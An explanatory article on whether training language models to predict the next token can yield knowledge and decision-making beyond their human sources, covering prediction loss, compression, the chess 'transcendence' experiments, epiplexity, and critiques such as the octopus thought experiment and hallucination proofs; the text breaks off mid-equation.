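# Can predicting text support pattern recognition and decisions beyond language?

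## What next-token prediction is and what is claimed for it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The first and longest stage of a model's training, *pretraining*, consists of *next-token prediction*. The model processes a very large body of data, mostly text, and training adjusts it to give high probability to each piece, or token, that actually follows. Some researchers think human writing records so much about the world that this training alone may equip a model to find patterns people have missed and to make good decisions in any task a computer can present. Others think text leaves out too much, or that likely words are a poor guide to what is true and what to do.

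### How a model learns to predict

A *token* is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts. It is usually a word or part of a word, but it can also be a digit, a comma or a line break. The model predicts each token from a limited stretch of preceding tokens, its *context window*. Developers tend to start with a short window and lengthen it late in training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models, gives a starting window of about 8,000 tokens and a final one of about 512,000.

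The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the tokens in its context window, and these probabilities add up to one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gets "I really like", and its score depends on the probability it gave to the actual next token, "chocolate". If that probability was 0.25, the loss on the token is minus the natural logarithm of 0.25, which is 1.39. At a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.69, and at 0.01 it would be 4.61, so the loss rises steeply as the probability given to the correct token approaches zero.

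The *prediction loss* is the average of these numbers over all T tokens in a text:

L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the true token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it. If the same model gave "really" 0.02 after "I", and "like" 0.10 after "I really", the losses on "really", "like" and "chocolate" are 3.91, 2.30 and 1.39, and their average is 2.53. Researchers also call this average loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity. With logarithms to base 2, the loss on "chocolate" is exactly 2 bits, which is the space needed to store the token for someone who has the same model. A good predictor is therefore also a good compressor, and some researchers use the two words interchangeably.

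*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the training loop. The model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, start at random, so its first predictions are worthless. The training program feeds in a passage and computes the loss from the probability the model gave to each true next token. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and the program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps with the next passage. The method can use so much text because the text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. The first pretraining phase of one fairly small model used 8 trillion tokens, according to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026).

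Researchers usually report loss on text the model never trained on, because a model can do well on familiar passages by memorising them. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain analyse OpenAI's figures of this kind for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Comparisons between companies are harder because, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), different datasets and ways of splitting text into tokens give different scores.

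### From predictor to assistant

A *base model* is a model that has only been pretrained. To generate text, a program picks one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The usual way to control these picks is *temperature*, a setting that makes them more random when high and limits them to the likeliest token when near zero. The program divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. If "chocolate" is five times as likely as "cheese" at a temperature of 1, it is 25 times as likely at 0.5 and about 2.2 times as likely at 2.

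Lecture slides from the University of Washington use the opening "The city of Paris is" to show how much a model's output depends on the rule for picking each token. Always taking the most likely token gives "the capital of France". Sampling from the whole distribution gives "accordion Tuesday gravel", which is presumably exaggerated, though thousands of individually unlikely tokens can have a substantial combined probability. Sampling only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90 per cent of the probability gives "known for its stunning architecture". The same model can therefore produce sensible text or nonsense depending on the rule, and a test result at one setting may not hold at another.

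Base models continue documents, and a question in a document often has something other than an answer after it. The journalist Kelsey Piper tried this with GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, for The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). Piper typed "who was the president in 1880", and the model carried on with a clause about "the first president ever to resign under fire". (It was Rutherford B. Hayes, who did not resign.)

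A better prompt can often improve a model's output without changing its weights. If a text opens with five questions, each followed by its correct answer, then a sixth question will most likely be followed by an answer too. Picking up a task from examples in the prompt is called *in-context learning*. Many tasks that look nothing like writing can also be framed as next-token prediction. To sort film reviews, for example, one can add "The sentiment of this review is" to the end of each and see whether the model gives "positive" or "negative" the higher probability.

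*Post-training* covers all later training. It includes *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, specific dataset, such as a collection of requests paired with good responses. It also includes *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes attempts at a task and the training program adjusts it towards those that score higher. The score might come from a person's rating, or from whether a piece of code passes its tests. A post-trained model still gives a probability to each possible next token and writes one token at a time, but its probabilities now favour tokens that lead to high scores, and no longer estimate how often a token would follow in ordinary text.

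The boundary between pretraining and post-training has become less clear. *K2-Horizon* describes a "mid-training" stage of about 1.9 trillion tokens, with data weighted towards long documents, reasoning and records of software agents at work. The second pretraining phase of ZAYA1-8B already gave extra weight to text in the form of instructions. A base model from 2026 may therefore have had plenty of practice at following requests before post-training begins, which makes it a less clean test than GPT-2 of what a model can learn from ordinary human writing.

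### What "sounds right" means

People often say that language models produce whatever sounds right. For a base model, "sounds right" has a fairly exact meaning, which is probable given the preceding tokens and the text the model trained on. Probable text isn't always grammatical. In a hurried text message, a misspelling may be more likely than the correct form, and many grammatical sentences are very improbable. Probable text isn't always true either. GPT-2's resigning president is made up, but the phrases describing him are typical of books of political history. Probable text tends to be true when most writers get the subject right and the preceding text is of a kind that is usually accurate, but the most likely continuation of a crank's pamphlet is more of the crank's claims.

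### Why the objective does not settle the mechanism

We can't tell much about how a model arrives at its probabilities from what it is scored on. For example, a model could complete "37 + 48 =" by recalling the answer from a page in its training data or by doing the addition. Both methods have the same loss on sums that appear in the training data, so only unfamiliar sums can distinguish them. Which method the model learns depends partly on its *inductive bias*, the kinds of pattern it tends to assume when the data allow several.

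In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a February 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues against inferring how a system works from the objective that shaped it. Evolution shaped human brains by selecting for survival and reproduction, but people doing arithmetic think about steps such as carrying the one, not about survival or reproduction. Alexander also draws a close but inexact comparison between next-token prediction and predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting itself. In both cases, learning to predict produces something other than prediction, such as knowledge about tigers that is useful for predicting them. On this view, anyone who dismisses a model as "just a next-token predictor" would have to dismiss people for the same reason.

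Alexander's concrete example is a study by researchers at Anthropic, who looked inside the company's model Claude to find out how it predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so predicting one is next-token prediction. They found that Claude represents quantities such as its position in the line as points on a helix-like curve in six dimensions, and compares them by an operation that amounts to rotating such curves. This mechanism is very different from a table of which tokens tend to come before a line break.

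This removes one bad reason for doubt but does little more. As a commenter on Astral Codex Ten noted, the essay argues only that the phrase "next-token predictor" has no bearing on whether models are as intelligent as people, not that they are. Selection for reproduction produced both mathematicians and tapeworms, so knowing what a system was optimised for doesn't settle how intelligent it is. The line-break study is also a favourable case, since counting characters is a small task with a definite answer and endless practice material. Claude may not have an equally orderly representation of how a disease develops.

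The loss also doesn't show which skills a model has at a given point in training. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Neubig (2026) tested four families of models throughout pretraining on simple tasks in retrieval, word forms, logic and mathematics. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in much the same order (a correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models), and they mostly learned tasks that combined several skills after learning the individual skills. A loss curve doesn't show this order because it averages over all tokens.

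### Four claims in one

Critics sometimes call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by likelihood without understanding them. The essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* objects that the phrase covers several distinct claims, and that critics who lose the argument over one can switch to another without acknowledging it. Enthusiasts can do the same, for instance when they cite a model's good marks in a medical exam as evidence that it would run a hospital well. The claim for next-token prediction is easier to test in four parts, each of which could be true even if the next is false.

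Predicting text can support decisions beyond language only if text carries knowledge of the world. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) argue that it carries a great deal, both in the facts people write down and in the vocabulary itself. Hardly anyone could invent words for exact numbers, they argue, but anyone who learns a language with such words also learns the concept. In their view, a language stores, in compressed form, abstractions that earlier generations worked out. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, the best-known dissenter, holds that language contains far too little of what people and animals know about the physical world.

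The next claim is that predicting text makes a model acquire this knowledge. Some predictions don't require it. Lupyan and colleagues note that a model can learn that "morning" often follows "Good" from simple word-to-word frequencies. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a July 2026 piece in the newsletter AGI Friday, gives the harder example of a note on a bat farmer who comes in with a cough and then, after a blank to fill in, "spikes a fever". A weak model can fill the blank because coughs and fevers often appear together, but the piece argues that to keep improving on such notes, a model must at some point encode something like a theory of the disease. This would be a *world model*, an internal representation of the states and rules behind the data that can be used for questions the training did not include. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has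 similarly argued that predicting text well enough requires understanding what produced it. It is an open question how much of the improvement in real models comes from world models and how much comes from learning finer associations like the one between coughs and fevers.

The third part of the claim is that such knowledge also works on data other than text, such as protein sequences or sensor readings, and reveals patterns that people missed. Applying what was learned in one kind of task to another is called *transfer*. Finding what people missed is a further step, since a model might transfer its skills perfectly well and only rediscover what specialists already know. Tests of this claim can be misleading because of *contamination*, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. For example, a model that reports a pattern from a paper it trained on has not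 discovered that pattern. A related idea is *transcendence*, which means that a model scores higher than every one of the people whose behaviour it was trained to predict.

The last claim is that all this supports decisions in a computational context, meaning tasks whose inputs and actions can be written as tokens, such as playing chess, trading shares and repairing software. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) gives an example of training data for such a task, a record in which the model's actions, such as a command to run a program, alternate with the computer's replies. In the paper's trial, models trained on both the replies and the actions solved about 10 percentage points fewer problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, than models trained on the actions alone. This is one result with one training recipe, and other groups do train on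 the replies, but it shows that predicting well what happens next does not necessarily lead to good decisions about what to do.

### The strong and the weak version

The strong version of the claim is that training on text prediction alone is enough. Taken strictly, this means the model can be given a prompt containing examples, but its weights can't be changed further. The weak version is that text prediction is a foundation for other training. A success by a post-trained model such as Claude can support the weak version if the later training would have failed without the pretraining. It is little evidence for the strong version, because reinforcement learning might have supplied the ability.

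Sources disagree about how much the stages after pretraining add. Lupyan and colleagues hold that practical tasks require only a "relatively small amount" of supervised training, and that this training works only if the base model is large enough. Raschka similarly holds that the model gains its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training gives it access to that knowledge. Piper, by contrast, attributes almost all the intelligent behaviour of today's systems to the work done after pretraining. GPT-2 is weak evidence for that claim because, as Piper concedes, it is a very poor predictor. Its failure to answer a question may also only mean that nothing in the prompt marked the text as a question to be answered.

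Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, leans towards the strong version. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) says that the other methods are "mostly *harnessing*" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a large body of "data", which need not all be text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, leans the other way. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) stresses that the pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Mowshowitz thinks a measure of pretraining alone misses "at least half the picture".

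## Theoretical arguments that a predictor of text can know more than its authors

There are several theoretical arguments that a base model can know more than the people who wrote its training text, even though pretraining adjusts it to match what they wrote. The arguments with proofs tend to reach narrower results than the informal ones.

### Prediction and compression

*Arithmetic coding* uses a model's probabilities to turn a text into a short code. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, describe it as repeatedly zooming in on the interval from 0 to 1. The encoder splits the interval among all possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the piece for the token that actually follows, and splits that piece in the same way for the next token.

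If the three words after "I" in the earlier example, "I really like chocolate", have probabilities of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.25, the final piece has a width of 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.0005. The encoder stores a binary number that identifies this piece, and 12 bits are enough. Storing the three words at the usual 8 bits per character would take 168 bits. Anyone with the same model can repeat the splits and recover the words. Worse probabilities make the piece narrower and the code longer, but the recovered text is still correct.

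In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (October 2026), Mazor, Morgan and Pass proved that the conversion also works in reverse for *monotone* compressors, whose codes come in the same alphabetical order as the texts they stand for. If a predictor's average loss on a whole text is within δ bits of the lowest possible, one can use it to build a monotone compressor whose codes are on average within δ + 2 bits of the shortest possible. Conversely, if a monotone compressor's codes are on average within δ bits of the shortest possible, one can use it to build a predictor whose average loss is within δ bits of the lowest possible. The 2 extra bits are added once per text, regardless of its length.

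One can turn a compressor into a predictor by feeding random bits into the decompressor and looking at which texts come out. Random bits start with a given 12-bit code once in 4,096 tries on average, so the text with that code comes out at least that often. Short codes therefore give high probabilities. The probability of a next token depends on how many random strings decode to texts with a given beginning, and there are far too many to count one by one. But if the compressor preserves order, these strings form an unbroken block, and a program can quickly find its two ends by repeated halving.

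Without the ordering, the equivalence probably fails. It fails if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe that they exist, and modern encryption relies on them. Goldberg and colleagues give an example of data that would then be easy to generate but hard to predict: a long scrambled string followed by the random key that produced it. A compressor can process the whole text and keep only the key, since the key is enough to regenerate the string. A predictor works from left to right, so it reaches the scrambled string before the key and in practice can't predict the string's bits better than chance.

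These results make precise the idea that a good predictor has found the regularities in its data, but they don't show that training will produce a good predictor. Goldberg and colleagues note that learning to predict every kind of data that a fast program can generate is infeasible if the usual cryptographic conjectures hold, although narrower kinds of data may well be easier. We also can't tell from a short code or a low loss which regularities a model has found, and easy ones such as spelling and stock phrases shorten the code considerably.

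### Modelling what produced the text

Sutskever's argument is about the regularities that remain once the easy ones are used up. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, quote an example he gave in 2019. Near the end of a murder mystery, the text reveals the name of the criminal. If a model can predict the name, Sutskever reasoned, it must have worked out from the evidence who committed the murder. (A reader who knows the genre could also beat chance by betting on the least suspicious character, so a single correct name wouldn't prove much. Consistent success across many unusual plots would be harder to explain that way.)

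Sutskever developed the idea in a 2023 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)*. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance. Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough model what "a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do, even if no such person exists. When Patel asked where the model would get that insight, Sutskever answered that it would come from the data of ordinary people, because predicting their words well requires understanding the thoughts, feelings and ideas that lead to them. He argued that a model that understands how such characteristics shape behaviour should be able to guess what a person with an unusual combination of them would do, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

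Predicting text perfectly does require modeling a great deal of what produced it, as the first step of this argument claims. The second step is much weaker. No text by the imaginary wise person appears in the training data, so the loss doesn't measure how well the model guesses what that person would write. Two models could have the same loss on all real text and differ completely on this prompt. One might combine knowledge from many fields into a better answer than any living person could give, while the other might imitate the wise old characters in novels. Which of these a model does depends on its inductive bias.

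Sutskever has since emphasised this gap more. In a second interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he described pretraining data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text", but said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and does well in contests, but is likely to have a worse career than a gifted student who practised for 100 hours.

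### Why predicting a writer can be harder than being one

A mystery writer may choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, which leaves the reader the harder job of working backwards from the clues to the murderer. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that text is often harder to predict than to write, so predicting it can require more intelligence than its writers had.

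One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer only had to multiply, but a predictor has to factor the product, which is infeasible for large enough primes. Another example is the results section of a scientific paper. The scientists recorded what happened in their experiment, but a model would have to know the outcome in advance to predict the numbers. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* also notes that a person may spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict token by token, with a fixed number of processing steps for each token.

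Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. An actor who can guess exactly which errors you will make, and then plays you making them, needn't be as error-prone as you are. A model, however, may be able to predict errors in a simpler way. If a child always forgets to carry when adding, the easiest way to predict the child's sums is to add without carrying. A model trained on many people's sums would also need the correct method and a way to tell which kind of writer it is predicting.

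Readers of the essay objected to its claim that the training task is harder than being a human. One pointed out that there is no fixed limit to how well someone can do at being human either, since more intelligent people do better at most of what people try to do. Another defended a more modest claim, that the training objective continues to reward improvement after a model reaches human level. This claim seems right, and it answers the argument that models must stop at human level because people wrote the data.

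It doesn't follow that models will surpass the writers they learn from. Predicting the list of primes takes more ability than writing it, but no realistic amount of training would supply that ability. The promising cases are those where prediction is harder than writing but still feasible. One might be predicting the results of an experiment when they follow from already published findings.

### When a predictor beats everyone it learned from

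The arguments so far don't show when a model trained to predict ordinary people will do better than they do. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) derives conditions for this in a simplified setting. In the paper, "experts" means the people in the data, whatever their skill.

There are k experts. Given an input x, such as a chess position, expert i chooses output y with probability fᵢ(y | x). For each input in the training data, one expert picked at random supplies the output, and all k are equally likely to be picked. A learner with unlimited data, and no restriction on what it can represent, gets the lowest loss by reproducing the average of the experts:

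f̄(y | x) = (1/k) · Σ fᵢ(y | x)

Each output earns a reward, for example 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. R(f) is the average reward that f earns on the test inputs. If the model samples from its learned probabilities without changing them, its score is the average of the experts' scores:

R(f̄) = (1/k) · Σ R(fᵢ)

In this setting, the expected score of a perfect imitator that samples at a temperature of 1 is an average of the experts' scores. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so the imitator can never outperform the best expert (Proposition 1).

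Under Proposition 2, a model that always chooses its most likely option beats the best expert if and only if a model that samples at every low enough temperature does too. Choosing the most likely option amounts to holding a vote among the experts, and whether the vote beats the best expert depends on how their errors are distributed.

Suppose three players face the same position. Players A and B each find the best move with probability 0.5, and player C with probability 0.4. When they miss it, each makes a different mistake.

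| Move | Player A | Player B | Player C | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| A's mistake | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| B's mistake | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 |
| C's mistake | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.20 |

A model that samples from the mixture finds the best move 47 per cent of the time, slightly less often than A or B. At a temperature of 0.5, the figure rises to about 70 per cent. It approaches 100 per cent as the temperature nears zero, because the best move is much more probable than any single mistake. The model then outperforms all three players, although everything it learned came from their data.

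Now suppose that A and B each find the best move with probability 0.3 and otherwise make the same tempting capture. C finds the best move with probability 0.8 and otherwise makes that capture too. The best move again gets 0.47 in the mixture, but the capture gets (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.53. A model at near-zero temperature therefore plays the capture every time, although C finds the best move four times out of five. If C made other mistakes instead of the capture, the best move and the capture would tie at 0.47, and the model would still find the best move only half the time.

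Zhang and colleagues also prove that low temperature is enough in two special cases. In one, a single expert knows the right answer but sometimes picks an option at random. In the other, each expert is perfect in one area and guesses at random elsewhere, and the test covers at least two of these areas. Random guesses are spread across the options, so the right answer remains the most likely. People's mistakes are rarely this random, and when many writers make the same error, a wrong answer becomes the most likely.

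### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained models on chess games from the website Lichess, where players have ratings based on their results. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others had limits of 1300 and 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. The models learned to predict the next character in games written as text, and never received the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

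The researchers then had each model play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, at three levels of difficulty, and calculated a rating from the results. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, they didn't surpass their data, as Proposition 1 would suggest. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass its data at any temperature.

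The gains at low temperature came mainly from a small share of positions. By Stockfish's estimates, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning for the model trained on the weakest players' games by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that low temperature works like a vote that removes blunders. A weak player can play sensibly for many moves and then lose the game with one mistake that most other weak players would not have made in that position.

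Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because stronger players differ less from one another, so a vote among them has less to correct. They found less variety of moves in the data with higher rating limits, but could measure this only in common positions, mostly in the opening and the endgame. Three models is also a small sample. Another possibility is that a model this small, playing without a board, can't get much beyond a rating of 1500, whatever games it learns from.

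The proof also doesn't fully match the experiment. It assumes that every expert could have faced every input, but after about move 15 almost every chess position is new. No group of players in the data chose moves in that exact position, so the model must be generalizing from similar ones. This makes the result more impressive than simple voting would be, but it also means the propositions don't fully explain it.

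A player rated 1500 is a decent amateur, and plenty of people play far better. The effect removes errors from what the experts already do, and Zhang and colleagues write that it offers no evidence that a model can find "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising".

### Three ways to surpass the sources

Voting is one way for a model to outperform its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call it *skill denoising* and add two others, *skill selection* and *skill generalization*. They tested these ideas by fine-tuning GPT-2 on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about a network of facts. The people and places in the network had invented names, so the model couldn't have seen the facts in pretraining.

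In the denoising test, each expert was right about a fixed share of the facts and made random errors on the rest. Even when each expert knew only 20 per cent of the facts, a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at near-zero temperature. About 20 experts gave the right answer to any question, while the other 80 spread their answers over many wrong ones, so the right answer was usually the most common. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

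Skill selection works when people write more about what they know. For example, a lawyer and a cryptographer might each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly in their own field and 30 per cent in the other's, so each scores 60 per cent on an even mix. If the specialist produces 90 per cent of the writing on each subject, a model that reproduces this mixture is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84 per cent of the time, which is better than either person, without any change in temperature. Proposition 1 doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

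Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, this route works only if the expert who is better on a question is also more likely to have written about it, on average over the test questions. This condition is plausible for specialist journals and less so for social media, where confident people write a lot about things they don't understand. In the experiments, accuracy could be high even when each expert knew only a small part of the network, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

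Skill generalization is the route that matters most for finding patterns people have missed, because it can produce answers that no source has. One expert might know who composed a piece of music, and another where that composer was born. A model trained on both could predict where the piece's composer was born, which neither expert knows. Abreu and colleagues argue that this can happen if the model tends towards simple solutions and if combining two facts is simpler than memorising every combined fact separately. Whether a real model has that tendency has to be tested. Combining two facts is also a modest kind of discovery, because anyone who read both experts could do it.

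### Structure that the generating rule never states

There is a more general objection to the idea that a predictor can learn more than went into its data. The process that generated the data is by definition a perfect model of it, so no predictor can have a lower expected loss. If the process is simple, there seems to be nothing complicated to learn. Finzi and colleagues reply that this overlooks limits on computation. A learner without enough computation to run the process may need to learn something else, which can be longer and richer than the process itself.

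They measure this with a quantity called *epiplexity*. Take all programs P that give probabilities for a dataset X and run within a time limit T. Choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is its expected prediction loss on the whole dataset. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, and its remaining loss is the *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity therefore measures how much structure is worth learning within the time limit, and the entropy measures what still looks random.

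A string of coin flips has very low epiplexity, because the best program gives every string the same probability. So does a string that repeats 01 forever, because a very short program predicts it completely. The output of a good pseudorandom generator also has almost no epiplexity for a learner with limited time. A short program produces it, but the learner can't discover that program and can't distinguish the output from noise. Data has high epiplexity only if it contains many nontrivial patterns that the learner can discover.

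The Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead, and a short rule determines each cell's next state from its neighbours. Repeating the rule produces stable blocks, shapes that blink and small *gliders* that travel across the grid. With enough computing power, one can predict the grid after thousands of steps by applying the rule thousands of times. A learner without that much computing power does better to recognise the objects, learn how fast each one moves and remember what happens when they collide. The rule contains none of this knowledge, and a program that uses this knowledge is much longer than the rule. Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of this kind of emergence.

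Finzi and colleagues do have experimental evidence from a simpler system called rule 54, in which a row of cells changes according to a short rule. One model had to predict a later state of the row directly, while another could write out the states in between. With little computing power, the direct model did better, and its estimated epiplexity rose at first as it received more. Beyond a certain point, the step-by-step model suddenly overtook it, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the model had learned the short rule and was running it. The extra structure therefore substitutes for computation the learner can't carry out. The researchers expect such drops to be rare with natural data, where learners can't feasibly find a short rule.

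Two further experiments test measurable versions of the murder mystery. In the first, a program generated sequences of 512 symbols using a table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each other symbol. The model saw only part of the table. To predict well, it had to use that part and estimate the rest from the sequence so far, and its final loss matched the theoretical value for doing both. The model had learned a method of estimation that the program generating the sequences did not contain. In the second experiment, the model had to predict the result of a scrambling rule from an input with some bits hidden. It could learn this too, but the computing power required grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits. Prediction can therefore teach a model to infer hidden causes, but the computing power this takes depends heavily on the problem.

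Finzi and colleagues also use epiplexity to explain why training on text tends to help with a wider range of other tasks than training on images. Using models of up to 160 million parameters and up to 5 billion tokens of data, they estimated the highest epiplexity for web text, followed by chess games, and the lowest for a collection of small images. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images counted as random, mostly exact pixel values. Estimates for much larger training runs, based on published formulas for how loss falls with scale, were also highest for text and lowest for images. However, the estimated epiplexity of images rose considerably when the tokens stood for larger visual features instead of raw pixels.

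This explanation is plausible, but comparing a few kinds of data can't establish it, since text differs from pictures in many other ways. A chess experiment supports it more directly because it compared two versions of the same games. Training with the final board before the moves produced higher epiplexity than training with the usual order. After fine-tuning, the model trained on the board first was about as good at chess puzzles as the other model and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

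Even so, epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, not what the structure is about. Finzi and colleagues stress that a high value doesn't guarantee good results on any particular new task. Much of what a model learns from legal contracts and novels could be useless for predicting how a protein folds.

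## Theoretical limits: what text leaves out, and where likely is not true

Critics dispute two assumptions behind the arguments for prediction: that text contains the relevant knowledge, and that learning to predict the text makes this knowledge usable.

### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model trained only on text can't learn what the text means, however much of it there is. They take meaning to be the relation between words and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate. Their best-known argument is a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes excellent at predicting B's replies. One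 day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only repeat something B said in similar-looking exchanges, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. When Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, it continued with "You're not going to get away with this!"

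One reply is that the octopus read only two people's messages, while a language model's training data includes plenty of advice about bears. Bender and Koller answer that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people always have new things to say and no stock of memorised replies can cover them all. That is a good argument that memorising replies isn't enough, but it doesn't rule out a model that learns from text how the things the text describes relate to one another.

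Program code is a convenient place to study whether a model can learn meaning from text alone. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained on every Java program on GitHub still couldn't run one, because the code doesn't show what the programs do. But programmers often include *assertions*, lines stating that two expressions should have the same value. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues studied how much a learner could work out from assertions alone. Their learner can check whether any two expressions are equal in a given context, any number of times, but it must eventually stop.

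Assertions are enough to tell whether two expressions have the same value if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as 2 + 6 does. For each expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds the first one with the same value. Two expressions have the same value exactly when this search ends at the same string for both.

The method can fail if values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of tiny languages that differ only in a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Each program prints whether some number n is less than M. If a learner has checked every n up to 1,000 and the answer was always "True", M could still be either 1,001 or infinite. No finite number of checks can settle this, so the learner will be wrong about some programs.

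This impossibility holds only if the learner must be perfect and the numbers have no upper limit. The paper notes that if n has a maximum, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 checks for numbers up to a million. Merrill and colleagues also say they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect these to be harder than code.

A later proof is more favourable to prediction. One sentence *entails* another if the second is true whenever the first is, as "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat". Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, start with imaginary speakers who choose at random, with equal probability, among all the sentences they believe. For such speakers, sentence x entails sentence y if and only if

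p(x followed by y) = p(x followed by x)

Everyone who says "John has two cats" also believes that John has a cat, so they are as likely to say "John has a cat" next as to repeat themselves. The reverse doesn't hold, because some people who say "John has a cat" think he has only one, and they never go on to say that he has two. The probabilities from a perfect predictor of these speakers' text would therefore show which sentences entail which, even if the predictor had been exposed only to text.

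The paper derives a similar but more complicated equation for speakers who try to be both informative and brief. Applying it by counting sentences in a corpus isn't practical, so a model would have to generalize from far less text than counting requires. The researchers estimate that testing pairs of four-word sentences would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and that testing pairs of ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷.

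Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested the equation on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. On general collections of sentence pairs, it detected entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The theory, which assumes idealised speakers, predicts that entailed sentences are unlikely to follow because they add nothing new. The models gave them higher probabilities than other sentences, probably because people repeat and explain themselves much more than the theory assumes. Models that predicted text better also did better on these pairs, so learning to predict text does seem to teach models something about how the meanings of sentences relate.

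None of this connects the word "cat" to cats. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) derives a limit on how accurately anyone can recover a speaker's meaning from text when it depends on outside context. For tasks on a computer, a developer can often write the missing context into the prompt. The objection therefore counts against the strong version of the claim mainly where nobody has recorded that context. It hardly affects the weak version. Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn meaning from text combined with other data, such as photographs, or from tasks that specify how pieces of text relate.

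### Likely is not true

Popular misconceptions are an obvious problem for a predictor, since an error that many writers share can appear more often in its training data than the truth. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that training would lead to false statements even if the training data contained none. They call plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*. Their proof links generating text to the simpler task of judging whether a given text is valid.

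Imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and the other half are errors picked at random from a set E of plausible errors. Any language model can take this test. If it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, count that as a judgement of "valid", and otherwise as "error". Then

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

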